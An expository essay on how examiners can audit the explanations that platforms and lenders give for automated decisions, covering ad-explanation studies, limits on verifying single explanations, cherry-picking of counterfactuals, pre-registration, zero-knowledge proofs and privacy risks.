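An examiner who collects explanations usually doesn't know the true reasons for the decisions being explained. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues avoided this problem by buying neutral holiday advertisements for Saarbrücken and Nice on Facebook and choosing who should see them. Volunteers installed a browser extension that collected the explanations from Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button. The researchers ran 135 campaigns, of which 96 reached at least one volunteer, and gathered 254 explanations from 14 people.

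Advertisers could require several attributes at once, such as interests in video games and photography. Andreou and colleagues ran 79 campaigns with two or three attributes, and every explanation named only one. When two attributes were of the same type, Facebook named the more common one in all 52 explanations. When the types differed, Facebook prioritised demographic facts, then interests, then the advertiser's own contact lists, and then behaviour.

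This order tends to leave out what a recipient would most want to know. People learn more about why an advertiser picked them from a rare attribute than from one they share with 900 million others, and earlier research found that people often regard behaviour as more sensitive than demographic facts. Andreou and colleagues warned that malicious advertisers could exploit the pattern to disguise discriminatory campaigns. According to Quartz, Facebook answered that it aims to catch such advertisers by reviewing their advertisements before they appear.

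Some explanations also made an untrue suggestion. The researchers set no location in 65 campaigns, but every explanation said that the advertiser might have wanted to reach people living where the recipient was. The researchers do not believe Facebook meant to mislead anyone, and think it filled in the recipient's current location automatically.

Facebook's explanations were, however, consistent across recipients. Of the 65 campaigns that reached more than one volunteer, 61 produced the same explanation for everyone, and in the other four the volunteers had different attributes. An examiner who pooled these explanations to look for unequal treatment would have found none, although Facebook had left something out of every explanation of a campaign with several attributes. When a provider withholds the same kind of fact from everyone, comparing their explanations doesn't reveal the omission.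 The researchers could see it only because they had chosen the targeting themselves.

Data from fourteen volunteers are enough to prove that the explanations were sometimes incomplete, because a single example would prove it. They are weaker evidence for the exact order of priority, which Andreou and colleagues present as likely but not proven. The researchers also found that the page where Facebook lists what it has inferred about a user was incomplete and often vague. They left for later work the matching process, in which Facebook runs an auction to decide which of the eligible advertisements each person sees.

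That matching has become more important. Meta, Facebook's owner, now offers advertisers AI tools that find an audience without detailed instructions. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 participants, and Meta's explanations for them, in early 2024. Among advertisements for local services and events, 67% had only generic explanations, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. A person who saw an advertisement for a clinic in their town would learn nothing from this about how Meta had selected them.

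The researchers had also asked some participants to tell Facebook they wanted to see less about parenting or weight control. A week later, most explanations of advertisements on these topics were still generic, so the participants couldn't find out why their requests had not worked.

Castleman and Korolova did not buy the advertisements, so they had to infer the true targeting, and they can't say how many advertisers used the AI tools. If an advertiser asked only for American adults, the explanation accurately describes the advertiser's choice. But it omits the choice Meta's system then made, which is probably why that person saw the advertisement. The explanations became less informative because the system behind them changed, though their format stayed much the same. An examiner looking only for a change of format would also have missed this.

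Similar explanations now accompany ordinary posts. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou studied the explanations TikTok gives for its videos. They describe how platforms replaced chronological feeds with algorithmic ones and regulators responded by requiring more transparency and control for users.

### Why nobody can verify a single explanation

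Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a provider that runs its model on a distant server to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their white shoes. A woman he refuses can check that her shoes are white and that he has not let her in, but not whether he refuses everyone in white shoes.

They prove that the same holds for any yes-or-no decision. Of all the possible rules that ignore skin colour, half would admit this woman and half would refuse her, so there are always many that fit her refusal. She can't tell from one decision and one explanation whether the bouncer uses any of them.

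If a bouncer turns one person away and admits another who differs only in skin colour, no rule that ignores skin colour can account for both decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair. Every model that uses a forbidden input to decide has at least one such pair among all possible cases, though finding one may take a long time.

To see how long, they trained 30 neural networks on the German credit data with 24 inputs, four of which they treated as forbidden. They then took 50 people left out of the training data and replaced each person's forbidden inputs with those of the other 49 in turn.

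| Details replaced | Share of decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% |
| Age | 1.40% |
| Employment | 1.86% |
| Foreign worker or not | 2.27% |
| All four at once | 4.25% |

If the trials were independent, an examiner who wanted a 95% chance of finding a pair would need about 70 altered applications when replacing all four details, and about 1,100 when replacing only sex and personal status. Pairs are rare partly because the networks made little use of the forbidden inputs. A model that relies on them more heavily is easier to catch. In the lending model, changing an applicant's sex alters the decision for half of all applicants, so five random trials would have a 97% chance of finding a pair.

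The method requires an examiner who can submit invented applications, because a pool of real letters will seldom include two people who agree on 20 inputs and differ on the other four. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that the provider can also slow down an outside examiner by limiting the number of requests. Andreou and colleagues ran into such a limit when Facebook stopped delivering explanations after about ten requests an hour.

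### How many cases it takes to check the explanations

Bhattacharjee and Ulrike von Luxburg asked how much can be learned from a larger pool. In their setting, an auditor or a group of users has a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each, but can't run the model on other cases.

They treat a local explanation as having two parts. The first is a region, meaning the set of cases around the applicant for which the explanation is supposed to hold. The second is a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions inside that region. The local loss is the share of cases in the region for which the rule predicts the wrong decision:

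local loss at x = probability that rule(x′) ≠ model(x′), for a random case x′ in the region around x.

The bank in the lending example could give the refused woman any of three rules.

| Explanation | Share of applicants in the region | Local loss |
|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses women | 50% | 50% |
| The bank refuses part-time workers | 50% | 50% |
| The bank refuses women who work part-time | 25% | 0% |

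If she received the second explanation, other people's decisions would soon contradict it. Half the part-time workers are men, and the bank approved them, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of five other part-time workers picked at random would contradict the rule. But this check works only if the pool includes people the bank approved. A collection of refusal letters alone, however large, would contain no contradiction, because the bank refused every part-time worker in it.

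The lending model is easy because each region contains at least a quarter of the applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality of a set of explanations as the share of cases in the smallest region. Writing λ for the locality, they show that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly as

1 / λ,

multiplied by a factor that depends on how precise the answer has to be. The reason is simple. If a region contains 1% of applicants, only one case in 100 is any use for testing that explanation, so an auditor who wants to see 20 such cases needs about 2,000. If the region contains 0.01%, the auditor needs 200,000.

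They prove that any auditing procedure will, for some models and explanations, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time unless it has about that many cases. They also prove that about that many are enough for a procedure that divides the cases into two sets and uses one to test the explanations in the other.

The size of the regions in practice is therefore crucial. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which all cases lie on three nested spheres that are very close together. The model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. Each explanation uses a straight boundary within a ball around the case, as methods that follow a model's slope implicitly do. For a case on the outer sphere, a large ball takes in too much of the curve for a straight boundary to fit, so either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases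 in its region, or the region contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of dimensions.

The limit is one case in 81 with five dimensions and about one in 1.2 billion (3⁻¹⁹) with 20. With 20 dimensions, even a pool of every refusal letter ever written might not contain a second case from the same region.

Real loan applicants cluster together more than points spread over a sphere in 20 dimensions, because many of the 20 inputs on an application form take only a few values and others are closely related. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that explanations from Anchors can be checked on tables with few inputs, because that method tries to make its regions as large as possible. They are pessimistic mainly about images and other data with many dimensions. They conclude that a group of users without access to the model can never guarantee that explanations of such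 data are trustworthy, and that an auditor with more access would be needed.

A low local loss would not show whether a provider had changed methods either. It shows that the explanations are true of the model within their regions, but a provider can change methods to conceal something while giving only true explanations. The pool of 200 letters revealed uneven treatment of men and women, though it could not have shown whether any of the letters was true. Even if a billion cases confirmed every letter, the uneven treatment could still be unexplained.

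SHAP falls outside these results, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge, because a Shapley value includes neither a region nor a rule for predicting other decisions. This doesn't make SHAP easier to verify, because other applicants' decisions can't clearly contradict a SHAP explanation. A pool does let an examiner apply the earlier check on reference data to several people at once. If two women both scored 0.4, but one woman's attributions add up to −0.2 and the other's to −0.4, the bank compared them with different people. The examiner needs each person's score and complete list of attributions, and a refusal letter that names only the main reasons contains neither.

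## Deciding what access and records the examiner needs

A refusal letter that names only the main reasons gives an examiner very little to check. More access makes more checks possible, but Hinns and colleagues conclude that cherry-picking among counterfactual explanations can be hard to detect even when the provider discloses its whole procedure. They therefore put more trust in rules that limit the provider's choices beforehand than in tests run afterwards.

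### A formal definition of cherry-picking

Take one refused applicant, x. The provider has considered certain models and certain explanation methods. Running every method A on every model f gives the set of explanations it could have returned:

E(x) = {A(f, x), for every model f and method A considered}.

A utility function u(x, e) scores each explanation e, for instance giving a higher score to one that changes fewer inputs. The provider is cherry-picking if it returns any explanation other than the highest-scoring one in the set.

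The definition needs a rule for breaking ties, because two explanations often get the same score. If a method involves chance, each random seed (the number that determines the random draws) counts as a separate method, so a provider that ran a search ten times must return the best of the ten results. The definition also assumes that the provider chose its explanation specification without regard to the results. The specification is the full procedure, including models, data, methods, settings, seeds and ranking rule.

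In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 is refused a loan. Any one of five changes would have got her accepted.

| Explanation | Income | Sex | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | man | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | woman | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | woman | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
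| D | €35,000 | man | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | man | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the provider's rule is to change as few inputs as possible, A ranks first. A provider that sends her C to avoid mentioning sex is cherry-picking.

### A criterion stated after the results

The last column shows how the same provider could appear to have followed a rule. After seeing all five explanations, it could say that it always returns the one closest to the applicant, which is C. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance" because the provider leaves part of its real procedure out of its account, in this case the criterion it actually used.

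An examiner would find it hard to fault the stated criterion, because distance is a standard measure and the provider could point out that B, C and D tie when ranked by the number of changes.

The ranking by distance also depends on how the provider scales the inputs. The table scales income and age by their ranges across the applicant and the five explanations, so one year of age counts as much as €2,000 of income. If the bank instead used the ranges among all its customers, say incomes from €0 to €500,000 and ages from 18 to 80, one year would count as much as about €8,000, and A would rank first again. The examiner should ask for both the scaling and the criterion, and for evidence of when the provider chose them.

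### What the examiner can find with each level of access

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the provider shares | What the examiner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full | models, data, code, settings, seeds and ranking rule | rerun the stated procedure and check that the reported explanation ranks first |
| Partial | some of these, such as the code without the seeds | estimate the missing parts and check for rough consistency |
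| Explanations only | the explanations it sent | look for contradictions among them |

Even with full access, the examiner can check only the procedure that the provider discloses. If the provider tried other methods and discarded the results, the examiner can rerun everything disclosed and find nothing wrong.

The test of full access used the Adult census data and the counterfactual algorithm DiCE. The provider ran DiCE with ten seeds for each person. It then avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status, without disclosing this.

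When the provider claimed to return the closest explanation, the examiner could detect the selection by recalculating the distances for the first ten people, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest available. When the provider claimed to return the explanation with the fewest changed inputs, the examiner could not detect it from the same ten people, because every reported explanation tied with the best one. Among the first 100 people, however, eight had received an explanation that changed more inputs than the best one available.

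If 8% is typical, a random sample of ten cases would show nothing 43% of the time. The examiner would need 36 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A stated tie-breaking rule would make a small sample more useful, because the examiner could also check cases where several explanations change equally few inputs.

Detection was much harder with the seeds unknown. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with 50 different seeds for the model and 50 for the search. They ran each seed twice, once with every input open to change and once with the sensitive inputs excluded, and averaged the results over the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search changed fewer inputs on average. It can do better despite having fewer options because the version of DiCE they used stops at the first change that works, so a restriction can steer it away from pointless changes. An examiner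 who looked for unusually poor explanations would therefore miss a provider that had excluded sex.

These comparisons used measures of quality, such as the number of changes and the distance. An examiner who can run the model can test more directly by counting how often sex appears. If an unrestricted search changed a sensitive input in only one explanation in 20, the chance that 500 explanations would include no such change would be far below one in a billion. Finding none would show that the provider had excluded those inputs, though it might have done so because applicants can't act on them.

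### Why explanations alone are not enough

Hinns and colleagues prove that an examiner who has only the explanations cannot determine whether one is cherry-picked if there are no limits on the model, method or criterion. For every conceivable explanation, some model and method would produce it, so the provider could have chosen from all of them. To clear the provider, the examiner would have to show that none of them ranks above the one it sent, and there is no general procedure for doing that. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice the set of possible explanations is finite, but it is usually far too large to search.

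Proving that a provider cherry-picked is much easier than proving that it didn't. The examiner needs only one explanation that the stated methods could have produced and that ranks higher by the stated criterion than the one the provider gave. Finding it requires knowing the criterion and being able to run the model, so someone who has only the provider's letters can't prove cherry-picking this way.

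Knowing the type of model can also help. Suppose a bank says it uses a scorecard. It tells a woman that she would have been accepted as a man, with everything else the same, and tells a man that he would have been accepted as a woman. Both statements can't be true of a scorecard, because being a man either adds points or takes them away, so the bank has misdescribed its model or its explanation method.

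Contradictions of this kind will be rare. The lending model from the earlier sections refuses only women who work part-time. A scorecard could make the same decisions by giving one point for being a man and one for working full-time, and approving anyone with at least one point. If a bank falsely called the model a scorecard, no two of its letters would contradict that claim. Retail banks often use scorecards, but Hinns and colleagues note that they do so mostly by custom, so an examiner can't assume that a particular bank uses one.

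### What each remedy rules out

A regulator who wants to make selection harder has several options.

| Remedy | What it rules out | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Name the method and settings | changing them unnoticed between applicants or reports | choose them after seeing the results |
| Fix and disclose the seeds | results that nobody can reproduce | try many seeds and disclose one |
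| Share the full code, model and data | false statements about the procedure | leave out other procedures it tried |
| Register the procedure in advance | changing the procedure after registering it | register a method it knows will miss something |
| Require several methods | withholding the result of a required method | choose the settings of each |
| Use a method set by the regulator | the provider's choice of method | choose a model that looks good under that method |
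| Require an interpretable model | a gap between the explanation and the model | choose among equally accurate simple models |

The bank saw its surrogate tree and published the flat partial dependence plot for sex instead. If it had been required to name its method, a regulator would at least have known to ask for the individual curves. Disclosing random seeds would not have helped, because the plot involves no randomness, and the full code would have reproduced the same flat line. Registering the method in advance would have prevented the switch only if the bank had registered the tree. Requiring both a tree and a plot would have revealed how the model treated part-time women. Using an interpretable model would have revealed it too, because anyone could have read the model's rule.

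Goethals and colleagues recommend requiring providers to disclose the explanation method and its settings as a short-term measure. They expect this to remove only some of the provider's flexibility, mainly its freedom to keep changing methods. In the longer term, they want governments to agree on which method to use in which situation, giving the people affected a say, and they want independent auditors to check compliance.

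Fixed seeds are a limited safeguard because a provider can try several and choose which one to disclose. In one set of credit records studied by Hwang and colleagues, the input that most often ranked first did so in about 70% of SHAP runs for one type of neural network. For an applicant with exactly that rate, a provider that tried three seeds would have about a two-in-three chance of getting a different top-ranked input at least once. If it disclosed the seed that produced that result, anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same answer.

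Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how results vary over many runs. For example, a bank might report that income was the leading factor in 14 of 20 runs. Hinns and colleagues suggest that policy should determine the seeds, so that the provider can't pick them. An examiner could also draw the seeds after the provider hands over the rest of the specification.

A failure to reproduce a result can have an innocent cause. Hwang and colleagues found that one of the seeds in a common version of SHAP had no effect in the setting they used, so two runs could differ even with the same stated seeds. Time limits cause a similar problem, because a faster computer completes more steps in the same time. Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to state their computing budget as a number of steps, or to name the hardware if a time limit is unavoidable.

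### Registration before the results

Registration is common in drug trials, where researchers file their analysis plan before they see the data. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends it for AI research too, because people who commit to their measures in advance are less able to report only favourable results. An explanation provider would register by filing the explanation specification before producing any explanations.

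The best argument for registration comes from research on choosing models. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) asked in *Adversarial Multiplicity* which audits would catch a developer that gets a convenient output by editing a finished model, or by training many similarly accurate models and keeping the one it likes.

| What the examiner receives | Edited model | Selectively chosen model |
|---|---|---|
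| Documents and outputs | not caught | not caught |
| Also the ability to run the model | not caught | not caught |
| Also the training data and code | caught | not caught |
| Also a registered plan for choosing the model | caught | caught |

The code and data let the examiner rebuild the chosen model exactly, but they contain no record of the models the developer discarded. Similarly, code that reproduces a partial dependence plot does not show whether the bank also used a decision tree to explain the model.

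Chou and colleagues reached these results by reasoning and did not test them on real audits. They assume that developers will be vague but won't lie outright. They did measure how often choosing a different model of similar accuracy could change a person's decision. For 48.5% of the people in the German credit data, at least one model with an error within 1% of a standard model's reversed the decision. The figure was 38.4% in the COMPAS data and 4.6% in the Adult data. Judging the models by several performance measures at once reduced these figures to 35.0%, 22.9% and 3.4%, so stricter performance tests limit selective choice but don't eliminate it.

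They also reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings. None of the areas they covered required registration. For credit, Regulation B guarantees access only to documents, while the GDPR also gives access to the model and its training data on request or in some cases. Idaho's law on risk tools for bail was unusual in guaranteeing access to both.

Chou and colleagues recommend registration for single analyses, such as an expert's report for a court. They think it suits models in daily use poorly, because firms keep updating them and can't foresee every change. They want firms to keep dated versions of these models, so that an examiner can check a disputed decision against the version that made it. An explanation specification may be easier to register than a model. A bank can retrain its model every month and still keep its rule of sending the counterfactual explanation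 with the fewest changes and breaking ties in a stated way.

Registration has a serious weakness here, because a bank that already has a model can try every method in private and register the one it prefers. The examiner can't tell from the filing date whether it did so. A drug trial avoids this problem when the researcher registers the analysis before the data exist. Some omissions are also predictable without any trial, since anyone who knows the lending model can work out that its plot for sex will be flat. Registration therefore protects best if the provider files before training the model, or if the examiner chooses the cases, reference data and seeds after the filing.

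Records of the provider's trials could fill part of this gap. All four families of method work by running cases through the model, and a single SHAP explanation can take thousands of runs. An examiner with a log of the model's use might therefore find runs that the stated specification doesn't account for. If a bank rents its model, the supplier may have a log that the bank can't edit. But a bank with its own copy of the model could experiment where nobody keeps a log, so a log with no unexplained runs would be weak evidence that the bank had tried nothing else.

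### Methods that the provider does not choose

If the examiner can run the model, what the provider tried matters less. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gives an example from empirical research, in which AI agents repeated published studies using many defensible analyses. In one case, of several ways to construct the sample, only the published one gave a statistically significant result.

An examiner could do the same with explanations. Suppose sex is among the main reasons for a refusal in 19 of 20 reasonable specifications, but not in the one the provider used. The provider should then have to justify its choice. But *When AI Analysts Disagree* stresses that this pattern doesn't establish selective reporting or intent, because there are many possible reasons to prefer one analysis. For instance, the provider might have used its software's default settings.

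A regulator could also prescribe the method. Hinns and colleagues favour shared standards within each industry, covering the criterion, the permitted changes, the types of model and the form of the report. A provider with fewer reasonable options would find it harder to present a convenient choice as an ordinary one. The earlier objections to a single prescribed method still apply, and Goethals and colleagues accept that no method is best for every purpose. A regulator could avoid the worst of these problems by standardising the procedure but letting the examiner request a second method.

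Requiring an interpretable model removes the need for a separate explanation, and Goethals and colleagues want such models to get more attention where the stakes are high. But they can be less accurate. In a simulation by Blattner and colleagues, a lender predicted default considerably worse with a very simple model. Their mathematical analysis concludes that banning complex models is the best policy only if the lender's interests differ greatly from the regulator's, or if a simple model loses little accuracy. Otherwise, the regulator does better to allow a complex model and require a description of it that focuses on the behaviour the regulator worries about.

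In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) consider how financial regulators should deal with models that are hard to explain. According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, existing rules would in effect prohibit the most advanced models if strictly applied, and banks could lose better tools for managing risk. The paper proposes that the required degree of explanation depend on the complexity of the model and how critical its use is. By that standard, a model that decides on loans should face stricter demands than an internal chatbot.

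An examiner shouldn't accept without figures a bank's claim that it needs a complex model for accuracy, because how much accuracy a simple model would lose varies from case to case. The bank can train a simple model on the same data and show the difference. The lending model's two-split tree shows no loss in accuracy.

### Trade secrets and cryptographic proofs

Providers also object that full access would expose trade secrets. A European court or authority can already demand the protected information, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling established, but applicants and private researchers cannot. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a technical answer, which lets an applicant check how a bank computed a LIME explanation without seeing the model. It works as follows:

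1. Before any applicant asks for an explanation, the bank publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the model. The code doesn't reveal the model, but the bank can't later find a different model that matches it. The bank also commits to LIME's settings or publishes them.
2. The applicant's request includes a random number. The system combines it with a number that the bank committed to earlier, and uses the result to draw LIME's altered cases, so neither side controls the draw.
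3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is mathematical evidence that the bank followed the stated procedure on the committed model, and it reveals nothing else about the model.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

A bank that uses this system can't make decisions with one model and explain another, change the settings for awkward applicants, or rerun LIME until sex disappears from the explanation. An ordinary promise to use fixed seeds protects applicants much less, because they have to trust the bank to keep it.

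The proof shows that the bank ran the stated method on the committed model, but not that the method was a good choice. When LIME counted all altered copies equally, it gave the refused woman's sex a weight of 0, and the bank could attach a valid proof to that result. This matters in practice because the variant of LIME that Yadav and colleagues consider most suitable for their system also weights all altered cases equally. They found its explanations about as faithful as those of the other variants, but on data where most cases could lie close to the applicant. That isn't possible here, where only sex and contract type can vary.

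Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that the system can't prevent a provider from training a model whose explanations look harmless. Preventing this would require a separate proof of how the provider trained the model. They regard verification as one of several conditions for a trustworthy explanation, along with faithfulness and stability.

Proofs that a model is accurate or fair have a similar limit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that a provider that knows the test cases in advance can pass the test with a model that behaves differently on new cases. They recommend test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. An examiner should therefore withhold the test cases until the provider has committed to a model, and use new ones for the next audit.

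ExpProof needs a moderate amount of computing time for small models. Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking one took about 0.12 seconds. At that rate, a bank would need up to about 125 hours on one such server to produce proofs for 5,000 refused applicants. But the neural networks tested had only two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. A bank's model could be much larger, and these tests don't show how long its proofs would take.

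### Privacy as a limit on disclosure

More detailed explanations can also harm the people they are about. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes how Luo and colleagues reconstructed people's private inputs from Shapley-based explanations on commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The inputs that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover. The attack worked even on people who weren't in the training data, so protecting that data wouldn't have helped.

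A bank therefore has a good reason not to publish every applicant's full list of attributions, or to send it to anyone except the applicant, but this does not justify withholding the lists from an examiner bound by confidentiality. To check the reference data, the examiner needs the full lists and scores for only a sample of applicants, and can publish the results as totals for each group.
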